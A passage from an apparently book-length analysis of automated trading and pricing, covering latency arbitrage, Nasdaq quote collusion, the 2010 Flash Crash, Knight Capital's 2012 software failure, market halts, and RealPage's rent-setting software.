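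The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races, measured one second later. Six firms won 82% of the races and were also most of the losers, as the model predicts for equally fast competitors. In the five-firm example, the market maker cancels in time in a fifth of races, but in London cancellations won only about a tenth. Slower firms supplied 58% of the offers that traders took in races, and they seldom tried to cancel. Aquilina and colleagues show that the model also allows this outcome, in which slow firms make markets, lose every race and charge a spread that covers the losses.

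Speed races between traders cost about £42,000 for each £1 billion of shares traded, or roughly £60 million a year in the United Kingdom. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate this to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). They also estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut the cost of immediate trading by 17%. They assume that market makers would pass on the whole saving, as their model implies. One of the three researchers had helped propose the reform that this estimate supports.

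An industry lobbyist called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, while the writer Michael Lewis called the market rigged. Aquilina and colleagues see some truth in both views. Latency arbitrage costs households too little to matter to their savings decisions, but the cost is significant for large investors, and the practice is very profitable for a few firms.

### When people set the prices

Before automation, investors often paid far more to trade, and in one well-documented case the dealers who set prices were partly to blame. In the early 1990s, dealers on the US market Nasdaq typed their offers into a shared computer system, where prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded stocks and found that for 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used an odd number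 of eighths. Quoting only in quarters kept the spread from falling below 25 cents.

Newspapers reported on May 26 and 27, 1994, that Nasdaq dealers had been avoiding odd-eighth quotes. On May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began using them. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, report that the average spread on these stocks fell by nearly half, and that virtually all the dealers they tracked in Apple and Microsoft changed together. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, studied 67 stocks whose dealers had started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers had stopped. Dealers often switched within a day, and spreads changed dramatically when they did.

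The Justice Department (1996) sued 24 securities firms and described how the convention worked. A dealer whose buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart was supposed to change them only in quarters of a dollar. Anyone who entered an eighth by mistake soon got a call from another dealer. Dealers who persisted got harassing calls, and some other dealers refused to trade with them. A typical complaint was "You're spoiling it for everybody." The same dealers traded with each other in eighths on Instinet, a private electronic system.

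The firms settled the suit the day it was filed, agreeing to drop the convention and record some of their traders' calls. The department could not legally seek damages or fines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated separately and also found that dealers had widely followed the convention.

Some economists doubted that dealers had colluded. Paul Godek, in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996), attributed the missing eighths to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favored dealer who matches the best price on the screen. A dealer who offers a better price may then win little extra business. In Kandel and Marx's model of such a market, from *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (1997), competition does not necessarily push spreads down to dealers' costs. These explanations account for wide spreads better than for their sudden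 narrowing. Dealers who had never colluded might still have changed their behavior for fear of publicity. But they halved the spread overnight and went on trading, so their costs can hardly have required the wider one.

The dealers did use case-by-case judgment to hold back from an action that might have won them orders. Their firms taught new traders that quoting those stocks in eighths was unethical and unprofessional. Though framed as professional ethics, this restraint protected the dealers' income at their customers' expense. Human judgment did not make such behavior inevitable. The economist Michael Barclay found in 1997 that spreads fell at once when stocks with few odd-eighth quotes moved from Nasdaq to the New York or American exchange, where people also set prices.

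### How much automation helped

Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) suggest that newer electronic networks helped weaken the convention by letting dealers make offers anonymously. Nasdaq's screen showed which dealer had made each offer, so the others knew whom to call. Simaan and colleagues predicted that dealers would use odd price steps more often in anonymous offers, and their results were consistent with this.

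The long decline in spreads has several causes, however, including changes in outside rules during the same period. The SEC began to require dealers to show the public the better prices they had been quoting on private networks. In 2001, US exchanges also replaced fractions with cents, which allowed much smaller spreads.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) isolated the effect of algorithmic trading. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange automated the publication of its quotes for a few stocks at a time, which gave trading software faster information about those stocks. Algorithmic trading increased, and spreads on large stocks narrowed. This is good evidence that the software itself reduced trading costs, at least for large stocks.

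In 1993, an investor who bought a $40 share at the quoted price from a dealer with a 25-cent spread would have paid half the spread, or about 0.31% of the share's value, to trade. In London in 2015, the average half-spread was just over 0.03%. The two markets differ in many ways, but the gap is so wide that replacing the dealers very probably left investors better off, even after counting the cost of latency arbitrage. Aquilina and colleagues note, however, that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The later race from milliseconds to microseconds seems to have benefited investors much less.

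### Auctions every tenth of a second

Exchanges inherited their first-come, first-served rule from the era of human trading. People on a trading floor could not tell which of two shouts came a microsecond earlier, so the rule gave nobody a reason to spend $300 million on arriving sooner. Computers apply the rule literally, so an order that arrives a microsecond earlier goes first.

Budish and colleagues propose keeping the software but replacing the rule, so that an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then matches them all in one auction at a single price. In the race above, the market maker would usually have time to cancel before the auction. If it didn't, the rivals would have to outbid one another, pushing the price up toward $10.05. The investor or market maker selling the share would then get most of the money that the fastest sniper gets now.

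With auctions every tenth of a second, a firm 100 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit from its speed only when news arrived in the last thousandth of an interval. In the model, the spread no longer has to cover losses from public news, only losses to traders with private information. Budish and colleagues told the US futures regulator in 2013 that auctions would probably make small flash crashes less likely.

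Other theorists expect speed to keep some of its importance. Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2020), in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, find that auctions reduce the profits fast traders make from their information. But in their model, some extra speed benefits investors because it brings more snipers into each auction, and competition between the snipers narrows the spread.

Critics of the proposal argue that continuous trading already serves investors better. *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?*, an article by the market maker Citadel Securities for the World Federation of Exchanges, maintains that most observers associate continuous trading with narrower spreads and more accurate prices. The firm has a large stake in the answer, but it also has some evidence from Taiwan.

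### Taiwan's move to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only major exchange that ran auctions all day, one about every five seconds. On March 23, 2020, it switched to continuous trading, keeping auctions only at the open and the close. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that the exchange's managers expected trading to become more efficient and wanted to give investors more information before they traded. If Budish and colleagues are right, the switch should have made sniping easier and trading more expensive.

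Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan with Hong Kong, which traded continuously throughout, and reports the opposite, that Taiwan had narrower spreads, higher volume and steadier prices after the switch. According to The Trade, a trade publication, the firm also reported that this made it cheaper for companies to raise capital.

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, studied the same switch and found that trading costs rose and the quantity on offer in the order book fell. Market makers also lost more to better-informed or faster traders, as the theory predicts.

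These results conflict, and the timing of the switch makes it hard to tell which is right. Taiwan switched during the Covid-19 market panic, when its shares had just lost $340 billion in two weeks. If Taiwan calmed down faster than Hong Kong, the difference would appear in Citadel's comparison as an effect of the new system. The Taiwan Stock Exchange also introduced new order types on the same day, according to its *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market on March 23* (2024). Higher volume is weak evidence of a benefit anyway, because races themselves generate volume, as they did in London. Spreads are also hard to compare across the two systems, because everyone who trades in an auction gets the same price.

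Indriawan and colleagues are somewhat more persuasive, because they identified the specific losses that the theory predicts and had no trading business to defend. But Taiwan's auctions lasted five seconds, about 50 times as long as the ones Budish and colleagues suggest. A wait that long has its own drawbacks, so we can learn little from Taiwan about how well auctions every tenth of a second would work.

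### Speed bumps

A smaller reform is the speed bump, a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. A delay applied equally to every message would leave the order of arrival unchanged, so the exchange has to exempt something. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds and meanwhile updates the prices of certain offers already in its book. Other exchanges have proposed delaying only orders that would take an existing offer, which would give market makers time to cancel their offers.

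A delay that protects market makers from snipers can also protect them from ordinary investors' orders, at the investors' expense. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of a few milliseconds for most orders that would take a posted offer. Large investors often split an order among several exchanges. When market makers on Alpha saw the first parts trade elsewhere, they could cancel their offers before the delayed part arrived. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that market makers on Alpha benefited but that trading costs across the Canadian market rose.

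Regulators in several countries have investigated high-frequency trading without agreeing on what to do about it. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the firms that win the races have a strong incentive to keep the present rules. So do the businesses that sell them speed, including exchanges, which charge trading firms for space beside their own computers and for faster data feeds.

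## The 2010 Flash Crash and Knight Capital: automated trading without a timely stop

The race for speed costs investors a small amount on each trade, but fast software that keeps trading when it should stop can do far more damage in a few minutes. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, much of the US stock market plunged and recovered within about half an hour. On August 1, 2012, one firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million through trades it never meant to make.

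### May 6, 2010

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published a joint staff report on the crash that September. The account below mostly follows the report's summary, which appears in edited form in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index and was then worth about $55,000. Since the morning, the offers to buy in its order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

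At 2:32 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a fall in the value of its shares. The joint report did not name the seller, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The company said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

A program carried out the sale under one rule, which was to aim to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least as large by entering some orders by hand and using several programs that considered price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with 20 minutes on May 6. The two days differed in other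 ways, but a person entering orders by hand would probably have slowed down as the price collapsed.

In effect, the rule used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. Suppose the market trades 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast firms then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000 a minute, the program sells 5,400, although no additional investor wants to buy. In the Flash Crash, much as in this example, fast firms traded contracts back and forth, volume rose, and the program sold faster.

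| New York time | Events in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sale begins, and fast firms are among the first buyers |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast firms sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast firms trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
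| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The program completes its sale while the price is rising |

By the time of the pause, the offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had a preset rule to stop trading if a chain of automatic orders was about to move the price by more than 6 index points, or roughly 0.6%. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

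Individual shares had a second crisis while the E-mini was already recovering. Many market makers had set their software to pause after a large price move so that staff could check what was happening. They wondered whether their data were wrong, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether a disaster had happened that they had not heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Some switched to manual trading but could handle only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

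Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Orders to sell at any price then met only placeholder offers to buy, some as low as one cent, which existed to satisfy a formal duty to quote prices. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel these trades. By about 3:00, traders had checked their systems and returned, and most prices were close to normal.

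### What the fast firms did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined E-mini trades from the day of the crash and the three days before, using data that identified each account. In a 2014 revision, they concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it".

Kirilenko and colleagues' final version, published in 2017, is more cautious about causes but gives the evidence in detail. The 16 most active accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Their behavior also changed little. The relationship between their holdings and the price was about the same during the fall as on the earlier days, whereas slower market makers traded differently.

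As part of their normal behavior, the fast traders took the last available offers just before a price moved. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of all sales that accepted an existing offer to buy, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step. This only speeds up an imminent move in a calm market, but it can make the fall steeper when everyone is selling. The crash therefore did not require any firm's software to malfunction or behave differently than usual.

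These findings do not independently confirm the joint report, because the report relied partly on an early version of the same analysis. Several of the researchers had also worked for the CFTC.

### Disputes over the official account

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. But share of volume is a poor measure here, because fast firms were passing the same contracts around. The joint report's figures for long-term investors are more useful. Between 2:32 and 2:45, these investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The program alone sold about 35,000 in that time, which is more than the entire difference.

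In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. He pleaded guilty the next year. On May 6, 2010, his program's large orders made up 20–29% of all offers to sell in the E-mini's order book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers, but his program canceled its orders at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall. The judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of prison because he had helped the government identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

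Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They found that orders several steps away from the current price, as his were, have almost no effect on later prices. Their analysis supports the joint report's explanation, a large and clumsy sale in an already weak market.

A third paper of the same name, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, attributes the crash to a broken link between markets. Traders normally buy the index where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive, which lets a seller in one market reach buyers in all of them. This trading broke down just before the crash, so the seller had to rely on the buyers left in the E-mini. Yueshen estimates in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the sale cost the company $98.6 million to $229.8 million more than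 it should have. That would be 2–6% of the sale's value, so the rule was bad even for the firm that chose it.

Nobody can test how the day would have gone without the sale or without Sarao. The sale is the best-supported trigger, but the same order would probably have done much less harm in a market with the usual number of buyers.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong at the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

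One of Knight's systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

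In July 2012 the New York Stock Exchange got approval to start a program for small investors' orders on August 1. Knight wrote new software for it and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The new software was supposed to replace the old function on eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight's procedures did not require it.

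From 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Trading opened at 9:30. Seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had bought or sold what the customer wanted.

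Senior staff saw unexpected positions building up as the market opened. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when volume was high. The technicians had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so they searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They also removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

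In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. The loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and it merged with a competitor the next year.

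Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Why a defect is different from a metric

The Knight episode is evidence of how fast an error can grow when no person looks at individual trades. A clerk who had filled a customer's order would hardly have gone on to fill it thousands more times. Because Power Peg raised no metric and its trades were losing Knight money, the episode is not an example of Goodhart's law or of software that dropped a scruple people used to have.

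A defect like Knight's costs the firm money, so the firm wants to stop the software as soon as it understands the problem, and an automatic limit on losses or positions will usually catch the fault. Such a limit would not stop a feed that makes money by spreading angry posts, because the company's figures would look good. Someone would first have to measure the harm separately and be willing to give up revenue to reduce it.

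The Flash Crash lies somewhere between the two. The selling program did what its users had instructed, but they had given it a poor proxy and no price limit. They also lost money, so they had good reason to choose a different rule next time.

### The controls that followed

Regulators and exchanges added several kinds of stop after 2010, and each acts at a different point.

- **Pre-trade limits.** In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block orders that are obviously mistaken, that duplicate earlier ones or that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. The software has to check these limits before the order reaches an exchange.
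- **Price bands.** From June 2010, a 10% move within five minutes paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes. Since 2013 exchanges have instead rejected trades outside a moving band around the recent price, and they pause trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.
- **Market-wide halts.** These existed in 2010, but the market did not fall far enough to set them off. Regulators later lowered the thresholds. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close now normally stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.
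- **Kill switches.** A kill switch cancels all of one firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. A person can use it, or software can trigger it when the firm exceeds a limit. US exchanges introduced them after Knight's failure.

The rule on pre-trade limits already applied to Knight in August 2012. Its staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, but the review mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system itself failed. The $12 million penalty was the first the SEC had imposed under the rule (SEC, 2013). A rule of this kind depends on how well the firm designs its controls, and a regulator may discover only after an accident that the design was poor.

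### Do halts work?

The five-second pause in the E-mini is the most striking evidence for halts, because the price stopped falling almost exactly when trading resumed. In their 2014 revision, Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses like this, each followed by an auction, because pauses remove the advantage of selling first and give buyers time to return. But Aldrich and colleagues, in a finding they call preliminary, point to another possible cause of the recovery. Reports of some trades in a large S&P 500 fund were arriving up to 90 seconds late, so traders may have been reacting to stale prices. The data feed began to label these reports as late shortly after the pause, at about the time the recovery started.

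The market-wide halt came into use four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. Each time the S&P 500 had fallen 7%.

| Date | S&P 500 at the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | −7% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | −7% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | −7% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | −7% | −5.2% |

Prices fell considerably further after two of the halts, so a halt can't reverse a fall that has a real cause. The halts may still have kept trading orderly, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, though the exchanges were partly judging their own system. There was no similar market without halts to compare with.

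Halts may also cause some of the selling they are meant to calm. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that traders who expect a halt will sell early to avoid getting stuck, which pushes the price toward the threshold, a pattern known as the magnet effect. China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. Its new system paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. On January 7, the market reached the second threshold about a minute after trading resumed, and regulators suspended the system that night. However, the thresholds were very close together, and investors had other reasons to sell that week. The first two U.S. thresholds, 7% and 13%, are farther apart, so traders have less reason to rush to sell after the first halt.

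Halting trading in single shares can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, US price bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders struggled to value a fund when some of the shares it held had stopped trading. As in the Flash Crash, many separate pauses made it harder for buyers to return.

### Crypto markets in October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges trade around the clock and have no shared mechanism for halting trading. Many let customers bet with borrowed money. A customer who puts up $1,000 as collateral can control $10,000 of bitcoin, and a 10% fall then wipes out the $1,000. To protect the exchange, its software automatically sells the position shortly before that point. The sale pushes the price down a little, which may use up the next customer's collateral.

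On October 10, 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000, and many smaller coins lost far more. The data firm CoinGlass counted over $19 billion of forced liquidations within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. Some exchanges closed customers' profitable positions to cover other customers' losses when the software could not find enough buyers.

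Prices also diverged between exchanges. The digital dollar USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance was valuing customers' collateral at its own price, so some customers lost their positions because of a problem on one exchange. The company later paid about $283 million in compensation.

A halt across all exchanges might have given buyers time to arrive and let exchanges compare prices, whereas a halt at one exchange would have sent sellers to the others. But an exchange that cannot sell a failing position during a halt may have to bear the loss itself. Borrowing was at least as important as the lack of halts, since US shares fell less than 3% on the same news, well short of the drop that triggers a market-wide halt.

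### What restored order

In the E-mini, a preset rule probably stopped the fall within five seconds, before anyone could have understood what was happening. In individual shares, people restored order by checking their data, returning to the market and canceling the worst trades. Knight's software had no preset stop, and by the time its staff halted it 45 minutes later, the firm held positions that nearly bankrupted it. The crypto liquidations slowed mainly because they had already wiped out the customers with the most borrowed money, leaving the software less to sell.

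## Rent-setting software and pricing algorithms

Apartment rents change far more slowly than share prices, so a person has plenty of time to set one. Large American landlords still gave much of the job to software, because they expected it to bring in more money than their staff did. Leasing agents and property managers had previously set rents case by case, often for tenants they had met. The results of the switch are some evidence of how much their judgment had protected those tenants.

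RealPage, a Texas company, is the dominant seller of this software. Its main pricing program was YieldStar, which it later developed into AI Revenue Management. In 2017 it bought its chief competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO). The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that RealPage's algorithms priced nearly one in four US apartments in multifamily buildings.

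### How the software set a rent

The most detailed account is the amended complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). It gives only the plaintiffs' side, and RealPage settled before trial, but it quotes many of the company's own documents.

Every night, landlords who used YieldStar or its successor sent RealPage private records of the rent each tenant paid after discounts, when each lease ended, and how many people had visited or applied. The two programs priced about 3 million apartments. RealPage also collected records on more than 16 million apartments through its other products.

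The software then forecast how many apartments in a building would become vacant and how many applications would arrive. If leasing ran ahead of or behind the forecast, the software recommended a new rent for each floor plan. It also recommended a change when competitors' rents moved, even if the building's own supply and demand were in balance. It based the size of the change on an estimate, drawn partly from competitors' private records, of how many leases the building would gain or lose at each price. RealPage told one client that this could mean "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for that day".

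The software's limits were one-sided and, like the revenue guardrails on Meta's fraud team, protected the main metric. The software never recommended a rent below the range for comparable apartments, but it could recommend one above it. Another feature raised the price of leases that would end when many other apartments were due to become available, but never lowered the price of leases that would end when fewer were.

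Each morning, a property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. The manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to decline them one by one, giving a written business reason for each. Preferring another price was not enough. Either a RealPage adviser or a RealPage-certified reviewer at the landlord then read the reason. If a RealPage adviser disagreed, the decision went to the manager's boss. One client complained that it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept.

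Landlords could also skip the morning review by turning on auto-accept. By default it approved changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, so a $1,500 rent could rise by $45 in a day, or $120 in a week, without anyone reviewing it. RealPage trained its advisers to suggest that reluctant landlords turn auto-accept on with the limits at zero, so that it approved nothing. The advisers then only had to persuade them to widen the limits.

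Former RealPage employees told ProPublica for its 2022 investigation that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the software's rent recommendations. The Department of Justice puts the figure at 40–50%, but it counts only rents within 1% of the recommendation. More than 85% of rents were within 5%, which is $75 a month on a $1,500 apartment. Managers therefore still used some judgment, but they usually stayed close to the software's number.

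### Empathy, caution and empty apartments

Jeffrey Roper, one of YieldStar's main architects, told ProPublica that leasing agents were often peers of the people they rented to and sometimes hesitated to raise the rent. "We said there's way too much empathy going on here," he recalled. This was one reason he and his colleagues wanted to take pricing decisions away from staff at the building. In 2021, after rents had recently risen by as much as 14.5%, RealPage executive Andrew Bowen said he thought the software was driving the increases, and that very few managers would have been willing to raise rents by double digits in one month by hand.

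Few companies have been so open about using software to get around their customers' scruples. Both men had helped build or sell the product, so they may have exaggerated its effect. But they presented the change as an improvement and had no obvious reason to invent the reluctance.

Some of the human restraint that the software overcame was caution or habit. In an early test at a group of townhouses in Houston, staff wanted to offer a discount because the street behind was closed for construction. YieldStar recommended an increase, and the townhouses rented for significantly more than staff had expected. The staff had misjudged what people would pay and were not giving up profit out of kindness.

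Many managers also hated empty apartments. According to RealPage's former chief executive, one large client had aimed for 97% or 98% occupancy in some markets. After adopting YieldStar, it found that it could operate at 95% and increase revenue by 3–4%. The Department of Justice reports that landlords who bought RealPage's advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to change leasing agents' commissions to match. Occupancy is a crude proxy for profit, but targeting it had helped tenants, because a manager determined to fill a building cannot raise rents very far.

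Tenant turnover at Camden Property Trust, which owned the Houston townhouses, rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006 after the company introduced YieldStar. Revenue grew by 7.4%. Camden's chief executive, Ric Campo, told a trade publication a few years later that "driving revenue and pushing people out" had brought in $10 million. When ProPublica reminded him of the remark, he said it sounded awful and did not reflect how the company now saw its renters.

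Staff sometimes resisted the software. Nicole Lott, a property manager near Dallas, said that leasing "slowed down to a crawl" after YieldStar recommended steep increases. She and her colleagues asked for a review, and the landlord raised rents more gradually. In Seattle, Tami Drougas managed a building without such software because she thought it "takes the humanity out of what we do". One of her tenants got an increase of about 3.9%, while a tenant in a nearby building whose owner had adopted YieldStar faced one of 33%. This comparison of two apartments is weak evidence of the software's effect. Drougas also said that low turnover kept her expenses down, so her restraint may have cost the owner less than the gap in rent increases suggests.

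### What happened to rents

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimated the software's effect from annual rents and occupancy for about 37,000 buildings in 50 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used surveys, press releases and social media to determine which management companies had adopted pricing software, and when.

Rent-setting software might respond to demand faster than people do, or it might set the rents that maximize the combined profit of all its users, as if they were coordinating. Maximizing combined profit would push rents up at any time, but responding faster to demand should lower them in a recession.

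| | Faster response, recession | Faster response, boom | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rents compared with non-users' | Lower | Higher | The same or higher |
| Users' occupancy compared with non-users' | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Effect on users as more neighbors adopt | Rents and occupancy fall | Rents and occupancy rise | Rents rise and occupancy falls |

In 2009, during the recession, users of the software charged nearly 4% less than similar non-users. By 2015 they charged 2.7% more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. The lower rents in 2009 are good evidence that the software responded faster, since coordination would not have lowered them. The 2009 occupancy figures support this only weakly, because the difference is in the expected direction but within the margin of error.

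Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighborhoods within the same metropolitan area. In neighborhoods where more apartments used the same software, the software's users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. The estimates imply that if YieldStar's share of a neighborhood rose from zero to 100%, its users' rents would be about 4% higher and their occupancy 4 percentage points lower. Responding faster to market conditions would not by itself produce both higher rents and lower occupancy, but higher costs in those neighborhoods could.

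They therefore built a model of how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. In this model, a typical building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 3% of its renters. If all the professionally managed buildings in the data raise their rents by 1% together, they lose only about 1.3%, because renters have fewer cheaper places to move to. So landlords who maximize their combined profit can charge a larger markup over their costs.

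Each assumption about landlords' behavior implies a markup, and subtracting that markup from the actual rent gives an implied cost. If the assumption is right, unexplained changes in the implied cost should be unrelated to the number of similar buildings competing nearby. For landlords using the same program before the 2017 merger, this test supported the assumption that they maximized their combined profit over the assumption that each maximized its own. It found no significant evidence of coordination between YieldStar's users and LRO's.

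Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the average user's rent in 2019. That is only about 1.4% of the rent, but it totals $105 million a month across 4.2 million apartments. According to a PYMNTS summary, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol offer a reason for the modest size. When most apartments are full, rival buildings have little room for a tenant who leaves, so they do little to restrain each other's rents even without coordination.

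The test also found coordination among LRO's users, which is puzzling because LRO did not rely on a shared pool of private data. Its developer told ProPublica that he had used public data to avoid concerns about collusion. Part of the explanation may be that some landlords entered private information they had obtained directly from rivals. The software might also have underestimated how readily renters would leave, which would raise rents without anyone planning it. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and do not claim to know how the coordination arose, or whether it was illegal.

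In theory, sharing data can also change rents without any coordination, because landlords with better information may set different prices even when each acts alone. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* and are developing a model to separate the effect of information from that of coordination.

### RealPage's defense, the settlement and state laws

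RealPage called the government's claims "devoid of merit", according to Fortune (2024). It told ProPublica that its software prioritizes a building's own supply and demand over competitors' rents, and that it lowers rents when demand drops. The 2009 estimate supports the second claim. RealPage also argued that its software reduces the risk of collusion, because landlords who set rents by hand typically phone competitors to ask their rents.

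The Department of Justice agrees that landlords made such calls and describes worse conduct. When a property manager in Minnesota heard that a colleague had held back information because of price-fixing laws, she replied, "That's a new one!" and offered to keep sharing. Like the Nasdaq dealers, these people were willing to coordinate without an algorithm. But phone surveys were less accurate than RealPage's lease records and covered fewer buildings, and nobody had to give a written reason for charging less than the survey suggested.

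According to PBS's *Justice Department accuses real estate software company RealPage of scheme*, RealPage's main legal argument was that landlords could reject any recommendation. Clifford Chance (2024), a law firm, noted that the original complaint used the word "recommendations" or a variant more than 125 times and did not expressly allege an agreement on price. In a group of private lawsuits, the court applied the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs the actual harm to competition, instead of treating the arrangement as ordinary price fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) reports that the court's reasons included that landlords had not fully delegated pricing to the algorithm and that there was no way to enforce its prices. Managers' right to reject recommendations therefore helped RealPage in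 court, even though RealPage had made rejecting them tedious.

RealPage and the Department of Justice proposed a settlement in November 2025. The table draws on summaries by two law firms, Wilson Sonsini (*DOJ Settles Its Algorithmic Price Fixing Case Against RealPage*) and Reed Smith.

| Practice described in the complaint | Settlement |
|---|---|
| The software learned from rivals' recent private records | Private data used for training must be at least 12 months old |
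| It estimated demand from nearby buildings | Its models may not estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state |
| Auto-accept came with preset limits | Users must set the limits themselves |
| Limits held rents up more than down | Limits must work equally in both directions |
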